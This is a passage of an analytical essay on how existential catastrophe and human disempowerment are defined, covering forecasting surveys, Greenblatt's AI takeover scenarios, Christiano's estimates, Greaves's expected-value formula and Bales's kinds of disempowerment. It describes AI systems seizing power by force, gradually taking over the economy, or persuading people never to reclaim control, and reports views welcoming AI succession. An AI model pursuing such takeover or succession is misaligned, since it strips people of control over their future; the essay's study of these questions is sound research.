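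The harder problem is that people can be satisfied with a life that others would call a disaster. Saudi Arabia, which the Economist Intelligence Unit classifies as authoritarian, scored 6.46, well above Bolivia. Outcome D, a permanent dictatorship with rising living standards, might score higher still. The economist Amartya Sen has long argued that people who live with lasting deprivation adjust their hopes to it, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of what they have lost. An AI system that could shape its subjects' beliefs would make this adjustment easier. Someone who equates well-being with life satisfaction can answer that outsiders have no right to overrule a contented person. Informed people defend both views, so the measure depends on a contested moral premise, though people can record the score without accepting that premise.

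### Displacement and takeover

Some participants and early readers cared more about an AI takeover than about death or collapse, so the institute also asked participants in what year, if ever, they would agree that AI had become "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, though three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

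The median concerned participant thus expected AI to run the world within about 22 years, but put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at only 20%. These beliefs are compatible because a displaced humanity could survive and even prosper. The displacement question covers outcome B, which the definition of catastrophe leaves out. It also covers futures in which people happily choose to defer to AI advisers, and some participants said they didn't necessarily regard displacement as bad. The Forecasting Research Institute conceded that its definition of takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

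Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the main definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe that Greenblatt expected from AI takeover. There is no obvious reason for the economy to collapse after a takeover, since AI systems might make it grow enormously, and those in control might keep some humans alive. Greenblatt listed several scenarios that the definition leaves out, including these two:

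- AI systems seize power by force and kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. The survivors get perhaps a billionth of all resources, which is still enough to support a very large population.
- AI systems negotiate legal rights, compete peacefully in the economy and gradually earn most of the world's wealth and power. They never kill anyone.

The first would count as a catastrophe under almost any simpler definition based on deaths, but it does not count under the million-year test. Greenblatt acknowledged that people might disagree about how bad the second is, because everyone now alive could have a full and comfortable life. The second is an existential catastrophe only if one cares who controls the distant future.

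One of the study's forecasts supports the objection. A concerned participant lowered their probability of existential catastrophe, partly because they gave more weight to scenarios in which AI takes over but humans survive, which they now put at about 10%. This looks like greater optimism, but under Greenblatt's definition, those scenarios are also existential catastrophes, so much of the risk had only moved from one kind to another.

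Josh Rosenberg replied that the concerned group's advisers had thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the danger, and that the forecasts seemed to support that view for this group. But he welcomed the criticism and said a better question would have to define AI control over resources and power. He liked Greenblatt's suggestion to ask whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to.

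That test is descriptive, but it covers too much. Many governments could easily kill or torture their unarmed citizens, and a benevolent AI guardian would have the same ability. Greenblatt therefore added the condition that the AI systems must be either unintended successors or intended successors that are "importantly misaligned". Roughly, intended successors are importantly misaligned if the people who appointed them would later think that a better-aligned system, or keeping control themselves, would have been much better.

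The word "importantly" makes the definition depend on a value judgment again. Greenblatt's gloss turns that judgment into a question about what certain people would think, much as the happiness survey does, but someone must still decide whose opinion counts. If a dictator appoints AI systems as successors and would be delighted with them, the outcome is not catastrophic under this condition, whatever the dictator's subjects think. Greenblatt also regards totalitarian rule that nobody can ever end as an existential risk, so the definition would need another clause to cover it. Greenblatt regretted that the criteria had to be so complex. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute went back to defining global catastrophe by the number of deaths.

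### "Similarly permanent and severe"

Surveys that nobody has to settle can use looser wording. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in California, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the results. Several of the questions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The group gave different versions to different respondents at random:

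| Cause and deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no deadline | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Of the two versions without a deadline, the second should have produced the lower number, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end or disempower humanity, but it produced the higher one. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the same pattern in 1983, when people thought a deadly flood after an earthquake in California was more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America. A specific cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. The difference between 5% and 10% therefore probably comes from the wording, not from researchers worrying more about control than about AI as a whole.

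A deeper problem is that "severe" in the phrase "similarly permanent and severe" has two readings. If it refers to how much power humans lose, outcome B clearly counts, because humans would have no more say over the future than if they were extinct. If it refers to how bad the loss is, respondents have to decide whether living well without power is about as bad as not existing. A researcher who gives extinction a 2% chance and outcome B a 10% chance could answer 2% or 12%, depending on the reading.

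On the second reading, the answer also depends on how bad the respondent thinks extinction would be. Someone who thinks a painless extinction would be only mildly bad should count many mild kinds of disempowerment as "similarly severe", and so report a higher probability than someone who has the same expectations but thinks extinction is the worst thing that could happen. A high probability could therefore reflect pessimism about AI or the view that extinction would be only mildly bad.

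The survey also asked a more openly evaluative question, about the long-run effect of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. About 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to the answer "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", compared with 41% to 51% for the versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment. Critics of the survey say that the framing of such questions itself promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

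People often drop the second half of the phrase when they repeat the results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the 14.4% mean as researchers' estimate of "extinction risk", although an unknown share of it covers futures in which people are still alive. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon".

Others have since reused the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version to the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of existential risk, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023, so these factors could well explain the gap without any difference in definitions. But we can't tell from the answers whether the two groups had the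 same outcomes in mind.

### One forecaster, two numbers

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop methods for training models from human feedback, avoided this confusion in 2023 by answering several questions separately. He gave a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of the development of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete, and a 46% probability that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in the same period. He called these figures best guesses that changed from day to day, with about half a significant figure of precision.

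*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces the parts that make up each total. The 20% consists of an 11% chance that most people die because of an AI takeover and a 9% chance that they die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war. The 46% consists of

22% (AI takeover) + 9% (deaths for other reasons) + 15% (everything else),

where "everything else" includes a permanent dystopia and people driving themselves mad during a period of very rapid change. More than half of the 46% therefore consists of futures in which most people are still alive ten years later.

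Anyone can check the first estimate by counting the dead, but calling a future "spoiled" both describes it and judges it. In about half of the takeovers Christiano imagined, most humans survive, and many of them might live quite well. Someone who saw nothing wrong with those futures could accept all of Christiano's predictions and still put the chance of a spoiled future at 35% instead of 46%, because the takeovers that most humans survive account for 11 percentage points. Christiano did not think the difference between death and a bad future mattered much for deciding what to work on, because a world run by AI systems that care little about people would probably be bad for people either way.

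The choice of number affects how other people see a forecaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Christiano's 46% among experts' estimates of "doom", while noting that definitions of the word vary. This puts him next to the AI commentator Holden Karnofsky, at 50%. Listing his 20% estimate instead would put him level with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, even though his beliefs about what AI will do would be the same.

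## Extinction and the loss of humanity's potential

Human extinction looks like the one catastrophe that anyone could recognise without a moral view, once they have decided whether "human" includes whatever replaces us. Greaves wrote in 2023 that premature extinction was the only existing definition of existential catastrophe free of evaluative concepts. The Forecasting Research Institute's million-year test, which is also mostly descriptive, appeared six months later. Calling extinction "premature" requires a standard for when it would be timely. People who agree on that standard and on what counts as human may still disagree about whether extinction would be bad.

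Most philosophers in this field prefer broader definitions, based on the loss of humanity's potential or of the value of its future. These also cover permanent dictatorship and unrecoverable collapse, but applying them requires a view about what makes a future good.

### Too early by what standard?

Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy. If every extinction counted, an existential catastrophe would be certain, so Greaves specifies that the extinction must be premature. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, and *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, so by that standard an extinction 700,000 years from now would not be premature. But it would be very premature if the standard were how long Earth stays habitable, which may be another billion years.

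In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) counts extinction as premature if it comes before "technological maturity", the stage at which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels. An engineer could in principle apply this test without taking a moral view. But by this standard, extinction would be premature even if humanity lived contentedly on Earth for 500 million years, never tried to settle space, and died out as the sun grew hotter.

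Bostrom chose this standard because mature technology could support astronomical numbers of long and happy lives. The choice therefore rests on a moral view, though people can apply the standard without holding that view. The philosopher James Lenman would reject the view. According to Bostrom, Lenman thinks it largely doesn't matter when humanity dies out, provided it isn't too soon.

### Who counts as human?

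*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses the narrowest definition of extinction, the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. This definition is easy to apply, but it covers some futures that hardly anyone would mourn. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Émile Torres imagines humans evolving into a new species over millions of years. *Homo sapiens* would then be extinct, but the change might be entirely welcome. Torres calls this the "Problem of Good Extinction".

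Bostrom avoids the problem by defining humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Greaves adds that the life must be sentient, meaning capable of experiences such as pleasure and pain. The three definitions treat possible successors differently:

| What replaces *Homo sapiens* | *Homo sapiens* only | Intelligent life from Earth | Intelligent, sentient life from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A species that humans evolve into | Extinction | Survival | Survival |
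| Conscious AI systems (outcome C) | Extinction | Survival | Survival |
| Intelligent machines that feel nothing | Extinction | Survival | Extinction |

Bostrom counts a world of unfeeling machines as another type of existential catastrophe, a "flawed realization" of humanity's potential, and he accepts that this classification requires a value judgement.

Greaves says she cares about sentience because she ultimately wants a long future in which large numbers of beings live well. If unfeeling machines replaced humanity and then created vast numbers of happy creatures of some other kind, she would not necessarily call it a catastrophe. So although "sentient" is a factual word, she includes it because she values welfare. Someone who values humankind for its own sake has just as clear a reason to prefer the narrowest definition.

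### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between the first two outcomes than between the last two. He thought the difference between the last two was very much greater, because survivors could rebuild and civilisation might continue for a billion years.

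The psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested this in 2019, using a catastrophe that kills 80% of people instead of 99%. Most participants thought that extinction should be prevented, but only about 23% agreed with Parfit that going from 80% to 100% was a greater loss than going from no deaths to 80%. About 47% agreed when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them, and about 77% when the researchers said that the survivors would go on to build a utopia. The most likely explanation is that violent deaths distract people from the lost future. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites the study and warns that its results depend heavily on how the researchers framed the questions. Even so, more than half the participants didn't share Parfit's judgement in the infertility case, which had no violent deaths to distract them.

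### Who denies that extinction would be very bad?

Toby Ord has probably done more than anyone since Bostrom to make extinction a subject for moral philosophy. But according to a review in The New York Review of Books, he sometimes took comfort when he was younger in the idea that the destruction of humanity might not be bad at all. The reviewer finds his later case for caring about the long-term future incomplete.

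Some doubts come from person-affecting views, which hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. If everyone died painlessly tonight, about 8 billion people would lose the rest of their lives, but no unborn person would lose anything. In outcome C, where humans choose to have few children, nobody loses anything.

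Parfit's well-known reply concerns a policy that uses up the world's resources. The policy also changes who meets whom, so the people born two centuries later are entirely different people, and they have hard lives. The policy isn't worse for them, because without it they would never have existed, yet most of us think it is wrong. Supporters of person-affecting views have developed more complex versions to deal with such cases, but Greaves thinks it is unclear what those versions imply about extinction. Bostrom adds that people alive today may also have a great deal at stake, because mature technology could extend their lives enormously.

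Other philosophers give far more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. On such a view, painless extinction might be an improvement because it would prevent all future human misery. R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that anyone who cared only about suffering should welcome a ruler who could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. This is a powerful objection to views that count only suffering, but a view that also gives some weight to happiness may avoid it if the future would be happy enough. Extinction might not even reduce suffering, since wild animals would go on suffering with nobody left to help them.

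David Benatar's *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) defends a more sweeping view, that coming into existence is always a harm. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. A person who is never born therefore avoids every pain and misses nothing. Benatar thinks humanity should die out by having no more children, though he does not recommend killing anyone. He should welcome the falling birth rate in outcome C and regret the conscious successors.

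Critics question this asymmetry between pain and pleasure. If the absence of pain can be good without being good for anyone, they argue, the absence of pleasure could be bad without being bad for anyone. Benatar answers that the asymmetry explains the common conviction that we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. Many philosophers share this conviction but explain it differently.

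Benatar also has a "misanthropic" argument, which Greaves cites together with work by the philosopher Todd May. The argument is that humans harm other animals so much that the world might be better without us. Unlike the asymmetry, it depends on what people do, so it would lose much of its force if they stopped factory farming.

Defenders of replacement by AI agree that a lifeless universe would be a loss but deny that humans in particular have to survive. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent robots as humanity's "mind children" in 1988, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in 2023 that people should prepare for AI succession and not fear it. The machines in outcome C are conscious, so the worry that they might feel nothing doesn't apply, and an objection has to appeal to something other than welfare. Bostrom quotes one such view from the philosopher Robert Adams,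 who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. On Adams's view, AI systems that carried on human science and art might continue the project, but equally happy systems with no interest in either would end it.

These disputes make extinction a poor example of an uncontested catastrophe, though a violent extinction would be terrible on almost any view because it would kill everyone alive. Most of the doubters would still want a word for the worst outcomes. Greaves expects them to apply it to at least some disasters that don't involve extinction, such as a worldwide totalitarian regime that technology keeps in power.

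### What Bostrom and Ord mean by potential

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, argue for defining existential catastrophe more broadly than extinction. In their example, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and prevents all rebellion for thousands of years, until a volcanic eruption ruins agriculture and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, even though most of the damage was done when the regime took power.

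Bostrom's original definition, in *Existential Risks* (2002), counts a risk as existential if its adverse outcome would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". One of the paper's categories covers futures that achieve only a tiny part of what is "possible and desirable". Bostrom conceded that nobody can tell which futures belong in that category without knowing what is desirable.

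Bostrom's paper considers a case in which what we desire includes the survival of as many people now alive as possible, and advanced technology will one day let people live indefinitely. If that technology arrives smoothly in 80 years, almost everyone alive today will have died first. Even a smooth transition would therefore be a major existential risk if "desirable" is understood in this way. Bostrom left open whether this is the right way to understand the word.

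In 2013 Bostrom added the word "desirable" to his definition of existential risk, which now covered any threat that intelligent life from Earth will die out prematurely, or will lose for good most of its "potential for desirable future development". But his treatment of extinction became more descriptive. In 2002 he wrote that voluntary extinction should not count as an existential disaster if it really were better not to exist. By 2013 he counted every premature extinction, however benign, and stressed that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition.

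The 2013 paper divides existential catastrophes into four classes. Bostrom calls two of them purely descriptive: extinction, and "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. The other two, in which humanity reaches maturity but uses it terribly or later loses what it gained, depend on values. This doesn't quite contradict Greaves, who was classifying whole definitions, since Bostrom's definition as a whole is partly evaluative.

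Bostrom's defence of a partly evaluative concept is sensible, because such concepts can still have clear cases. "Democracy" is partly evaluative too, yet everyone can see that a black hole isn't a democracy. Similarly, almost everyone would agree that humanity's potential had been wasted if a few miserable survivors lived in a wrecked ecosystem with powerful technology standing unused. Outcomes B and D are less clear. People live well in both, and whether humanity has lost its potential depends on how much freedom and control matter.

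Bostrom's advice for disputed cases is to treat an outcome as an existential risk if we reasonably judge that it *might* be existentially bad. In outcome C, AI systems replace humans, which might be a terrible loss. But Bostrom also thinks that permanently preventing any radical change in human nature might be an existential catastrophe. Anyone who takes both possibilities seriously has to classify both the replacement of humanity and a permanent ban on it as existential risks, so the classification doesn't help them choose between the two.

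Ord's definition is the shortest: existential risks are those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (*The Precipice*, 2020). Forecasters later tried to turn it into a question they could settle. The definition drops the word "desirable", but Ord explains that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures", so it still requires a judgement about which futures are bad. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Convergence Analysis' guide to these concepts, quotes Ord as deliberately leaving open how the set of possible futures determines our potential, and how much of that potential humanity must lose for a catastrophe to count as existential.

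Ord accepts that preserving the world as it is today could be an existential catastrophe, if humanity could have achieved far more. He compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child isn't suffering now, but the parents have closed off most of what the child could have become. The comparison is persuasive only up to a point. Most people know roughly what education does for a child because they have met educated adults, but nobody has seen a mature civilisation, and people disagree about what one would be like.

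### From potential to expected value

Greaves asks what "potential" could mean and rejects two answers. One is the value of the best future that remains possible, but almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a freak quantum fluctuation could in theory reassemble humanity, so extinction would not reduce our potential by this measure.

Greaves's more realistic example is a worldwide dictatorship that will very likely last until humanity dies out but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, because people might overthrow the regime and go on to achieve it. If potential means the best possible future, the takeover has destroyed none of it. She thinks such a takeover should clearly count as an existential catastrophe, and it would be strange if a 1% chance of overthrow meant that it didn't.

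The other answer defines humanity's potential as the value it could expect if it acted as well as possible. This definition leaves out cases it should include. A permanent dictatorship is frightening because we don't expect people under it to do what would be best, yet humanity's potential under it might still be excellent on this measure.

Greaves concludes that the dictatorship matters because it moves a large amount of probability from very good futures to very bad ones. Expected value measures this shift because it weights each future by its probability. She thinks "potential", properly understood, already means expected value, so people might as well use that term. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had reached a similar definition in 2015.

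An existential catastrophe could also be defined by the value an event actually destroys. Greaves points out that even trivial acts can have huge unforeseen effects. If someone helps a stranger across the road, the delay may change which children are born, and one of their descendants may become a world dictator, in which case helping the stranger would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange, though not absurd, and regards the definition as a reasonable alternative.

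### The formula at work

Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. To find the value of that future, she compares it with what would remain if humanity died out immediately and painlessly. An event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V after *C*] > α × (E[V] − E[V after painless extinction]).

Here V is the value of how things turn out, E[V] is its expected value as things stand, and α is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. She thinks some arbitrariness is appropriate because the concept is vague.

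Suppose the expected value of the future is 100, painless extinction would reduce it to 0, and α is 0.5. The loss must then exceed

0.5 × (100 − 0) = 50.

Consider Greaves's dictatorship. Say that a permanent dictatorship is worth 0.8 and a free future 120. (Today's figure is 100 and not 120 because things may still go wrong.) With a 1% chance of escape, the expected value after the takeover is

0.01 × 120 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 1.992, or about 2.

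The loss is 98, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe even at an α of 0.9. If the rulers later remove the last chance of escape, the value falls from about 2 to 0.8. This loses more than half of the remaining value, so at an α of 0.5 it is a second existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept this result. They call a successful escape an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases expected value.

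If someone values outcome D, the dictatorship with rising living standards, at 60, the loss is 40, which is below 50, so D isn't an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks that life without political freedom is worth very little might value the same future at 2. The loss is then 98, and D is an existential catastrophe. The two people may agree about every fact, including how long the regime will last and how rich its subjects will become. The formula is exact, but whether D counts as an existential catastrophe under it depends on how much a person values freedom.

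"After *C*" also needs care, because it could mean "after we learn that *C* has happened". Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI has secretly made permanent while its subjects still hope to overthrow it. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that it is permanent. By the figures above, they would value their future at about 84, and that estimate would fall to 0.8 if they discovered the truth. The discovery would look like an existential catastrophe, although it changed only what people know. Greaves therefore prefers to ask what the event would *cause*, holding everything before it fixed. This attributes the loss to the takeover rather than to its discovery. The refinement concerns probability and causation, not morality, so people with different values can accept it.

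### When extinction isn't the worst case

The formula uses extinction to measure how large a loss must be. Greaves says that definitions of this kind pick out very bad events only if premature extinction would be enormously bad. Someone who doesn't think it would be that bad gets strange results. The table varies only the value of painless extinction, keeping the future's expected value at 100 and α at 0.5.

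| Value of painless extinction | Loss an event must exceed | What counts as an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | The dictatorship valued at 2 |
| 90 | 5 | Also the dictatorship valued at 60, and any event that lowers the value to 94 |
| 100 | 0 | Any loss at all, however trivial |
| 110 | −5 | Even an improvement to 104 |

If extinction is exactly as good as survival, the right-hand side of the formula is zero. An event that makes the future worse by a millionth of a point then qualifies as an existential catastrophe, whereas extinction itself does not. If extinction would be better than survival, the right-hand side is negative:

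0.5 × (100 − 110) = −5.

An event that raises the value from 100 to 104 is a "loss" of −4. Since −4 is greater than −5, the event counts as an existential catastrophe, even though it made the world better.

Greaves would not use the formula in such cases. She says people who don't think extinction is very bad need a different benchmark, which should depend on their reasons. If their reason is the harm humans do to animals, she suggests measuring a catastrophe by the value of human lives alone. She leaves the other cases open.

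A view on which extinction is extremely bad can still change which events the formula counts. Suppose V includes only the welfare of people now alive, as on a simple person-affecting view. Extinction would then destroy nearly everything of value, so the benchmark works. But an event would qualify only if it destroyed more than half of these people's remaining welfare. A disaster that killed 11% of humanity would fall far short. A plague that made everyone infertile would also fall far short, unless childlessness made people miserable enough to lose that much welfare.

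### Going descriptive

A definition might be able to keep the formula's breadth without using the word "value". Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves, in correspondence, that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. For example, it might make existential risk easier to discuss in scientific settings that discourage openly evaluative language.

Greaves doubts this is a good reason. Researchers can keep an evaluative concept, use it to decide which events matter, and then study those events in plainer terms. A political scientist who wants to know whether AI surveillance makes dictatorships last longer doesn't need a definition of catastrophe.

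Greaves sees more merit in "going descriptive", starting from an evaluative definition and replacing or supplementing its language with descriptive terms that pick out the important cases. Her example is the word "permanent". Suppose a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss of value could be as great as in extinction, so the evaluative definition would count it. Requiring the loss to be permanent excludes it. Greaves includes the word in her preferred definition because the cases that really worry people involve losses that last for the whole future.

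She calls the sadist unrealistic and excludes the case for a practical reason. Someone who prioritizes preventing suffering could reply that the definition now leaves out what might be the worst event in history. The case may also become realistic if software minds can suffer and someone can copy them easily. Greaves acknowledges that a descriptive definition, though more informative, is less simple and narrower. The forecasters' million-year test is also narrow, since it leaves out the AI takeovers that Ryan Greenblatt feared most.

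### Whose idea of progress?

Cremer and Kemp make a broader objection to defining existential risk by lost value. They argue that the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three views. Transhumanists value exploring new and enhanced forms of life. Total utilitarians seek the greatest possible sum of well-being. Strong longtermists think that in some situations we ought to do whatever has the best expected effects on the far future. Few people accept all three views, and Cremer and Kemp think it is undemocratic for a small, influential group to define a danger to everyone.

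Their best example is permanent stagnation. Suppose humanity lives sustainably and fairly on Earth for the next billion years, with no major technological progress. Bostrom classifies this as an existential catastrophe, like extinction in a nuclear war. He also describes his four classes of existential catastrophe as comparably serious.

Bostrom's own figures show why. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would add up to at least 10^16 lives of normal length. A civilisation that spread through space and ran minds on computers could support 10^52. Even if the larger figure has only a 1% chance of being right, it contributes

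0.01 × 10^52 = 10^50

lives to the expected total. Staying on Earth would then preserve only one part in 10^34 of what humanity could expect. For someone who adds up lives in this way, a billion good years on Earth are almost indistinguishable from extinction. For nearly everyone else, that is a reason not to add up lives in this way.

In a 2021 essay for *Aeon*, Torres objects that this way of thinking trivialises real disasters. In 2002, Bostrom called the worst wars and plagues in history "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". By the same arithmetic, the 30 million deaths in outcome A are about three billionths of the lives that humanity could expect even if it never left Earth. Bostrom can fairly reply that the passage acknowledges how tragic such events are for the people affected, and that its claim is about the long-term fate of the species. That claim may well be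 true, but a definition that treats outcome A as less catastrophic than a prosperous billion-year plateau depends on a contested view of what matters.

Bostrom's main defence is that many moral outlooks support preventing existential catastrophe. These include Adams's loyalty to the human project and views that appeal to our duties as custodians of what earlier generations left us, or to what people would choose after informed democratic debate. Cremer and Kemp reply that such outlooks explain why extinction matters but do not support strong longtermism. They seem to be right about stagnation, since someone who wants to pass on humanity's inheritance has a reason to fear nuclear war but no obvious reason to mind if their descendants never settle another galaxy.

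The objection has less force against definitions based on expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that "value" means whatever we care about and want in the world. A person who thinks the sustainable plateau is worth 90 out of 100 can enter that figure in Greaves's formula, and the plateau then doesn't count as a catastrophe. People can use the formula without valuing growth or space travel, but they must compare whole futures on a single scale, which those who think in terms of rights or duties may refuse to do.

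Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study extinction and global catastrophes separately from the ethics of whether extinction is bad and which forms of society are good. This separation works well for studying how a pathogen spreads or how an AI system might escape control. But researchers who look beyond extinction still have to choose which lasting changes to study, and they would include a permanent dictatorship only because people think it would be bad. Greaves similarly suggests using an evaluative concept to choose the events and plainer terms to study them. She disagrees with Cremer and Kemp mainly about whether the value judgement belongs in the definition. Cremer and Kemp also want the wider public to have a much larger part in making that judgement.

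## Human disempowerment

People who disagree about whether a dictatorship destroys humanity's potential can still agree that its subjects have lost power. A definition based on lost power rather than lost value might therefore cover outcomes B and D without a theory of what makes a future good. The idea is already widely used. AI Impacts, for example, put "disempowerment" beside extinction in its survey questions. But power takes several forms, and some are hard to describe without judging who ought to have power.

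### Three ways to lose power

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes three things that might happen to people if AI systems seized power:

- *Domination*: AI systems have illegitimate power over people, which lets them make people do things they otherwise wouldn't.
- *Incapacitation*: people lose the capacity to build a flourishing life, including the ability to get food and shelter, form social connections and find meaning.
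- *Disenfranchisement*: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

The word "illegitimate" makes domination a thick term. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach has power over the players but doesn't disempower them, because they consent and the coach uses the power to help them. An AI system might instead pay people well to work towards its own goals. On one view that Allen discusses, this is domination because the system isn't using its power for the workers' benefit, but on another it isn't, because they benefit anyway. Observers could agree about who gives the orders, who obeys and who gains, and still disagree about whether anyone is dominated.

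Philosophers also disagree about whether people are made unfree by power that is never used over them. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment. Robert Sparrow applies this argument to AI and concludes that even a friendly AI would be our master. Someone who thinks freedom is the absence of interference would see no loss of freedom until the AI interfered.

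Incapacitation is thick because of the term "flourishing". Some parts of flourishing are easy to check, such as whether people have enough to eat, but others depend on what a good life contains. People in outcome B live long and well, so they don't seem incapacitated, but anyone who agrees with Aristotle that a good human life includes taking part in politics will say they are.

The definition of disenfranchisement comes closest to being descriptive, since humanity can have influence over civilisation whether or not it deserves any. The word itself is less neutral, because in ordinary English people are disenfranchised only if they ought to have had a vote. Toddlers, for example, can't vote but are not usually called disenfranchised.

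Bales doesn't remove the evaluative language, and says that avoiding thick concepts would be "needlessly constraining". The paper mostly leaves open how bad each kind of disempowerment is, and whether some kinds might even be desirable. That is reasonable, because its main question is whether a powerful AI would disempower people at all. But a definition of catastrophe can't leave these questions open, as one of Bales's cases shows. In it, humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and runs a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People have no say in nearly everything that happens in the galaxy, but they keep almost everything they have today. Bales thinks that the more undesirable this outcome is, the more reasonable it is to call it disempowerment, so one can't fully settle what the word covers without settling the moral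 question of how bad such outcomes are.

### Measuring who is in charge

A descriptive definition of disenfranchisement needs a measure of influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests several for monitoring a trend, including the share of national income that goes to workers and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. As definitions of catastrophe, these measures and the obvious alternatives all miss some cases and wrongly include others.

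Workers have received about 60% of national income in the United States for more than a century. If AI systems did all the work, that share would fall to zero, but people might own the AI companies, live on the dividends and vote on how to tax them. The share of income that goes to humans from any source is therefore a better measure. It is close to 100% today, but it would stay there in outcome D, where humans own everything and most of them have no say, and could stay there in outcome B if the AI systems that make every decision own no property.

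The income measure also covers futures that some people would welcome. In a comment on Leong's forum post *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett describes a world in which humans receive less than 1% of all income but have a high standard of living and are generally treated well. If AI made the world economy 1,000 times as large and the human population stayed the same, a 1% share would give the average person ten times today's income.

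Another approach is to count the decisions that people and AI systems make. Email filters already sort billions of messages a day, so a simple count might show that software runs the world now. It might also show that people were in charge if they chose their own meals, jobs and spouses while AI systems set interest rates and commanded armies. Kulveit and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only "major" decisions, but then somebody has to judge which decisions are major. A threshold in dollars would avoid that judgement, but it would exclude decisions whose importance isn't financial, such as abolishing elections. Counting decisions would also miss cases where people decide everything themselves but AI systems shape what they want. Bales doesn't classify this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues.

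Ryan Greenblatt's test, whether AI systems could easily kill everyone if they chose to, doesn't require anyone to rank decisions. But it misses a version of the galaxy case in which AI systems control everything except Earth, which humans keep only because their weapons are destructive enough to deter an attack. The test can also wrongly indicate disempowerment, because the power to destroy doesn't imply the power to govern. The crew of a nuclear submarine could destroy dozens of cities but has no say over taxes or schools. An AI system might be able to release a pathogen that would kill everyone while people still made all the decisions.

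Nobody in outcome B can take control back, so a definition could count people as disempowered if they would fail to regain control even if most of them tried. This definition misses a world where they would succeed but AI systems have persuaded them never to try. It also wrongly includes an irrevocable treaty that lets an AI system block the building of nuclear weapons and do nothing else. To exclude the treaty, the definition has to state how much control people must lose, which again means deciding which kinds of control matter. Measuring power by the number of options people have left is more general but also has problems.

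### From losing power to catastrophe

Even a perfect measure of disempowerment would not show that disempowerment is catastrophic. Barnett's comment was a reply to the philosopher Leonard Dung, who argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Dung defines this as humanity being permanently unable to determine its own future. Barnett objected that the definition doesn't distinguish the comfortable world with 1% of income from one in which AI systems keep people poor and oppressed. He considers the comfortable world acceptable and more or less the default outcome, and accused Dung of showing that some outcome in this wide range could happen and then implying that it would be bad.

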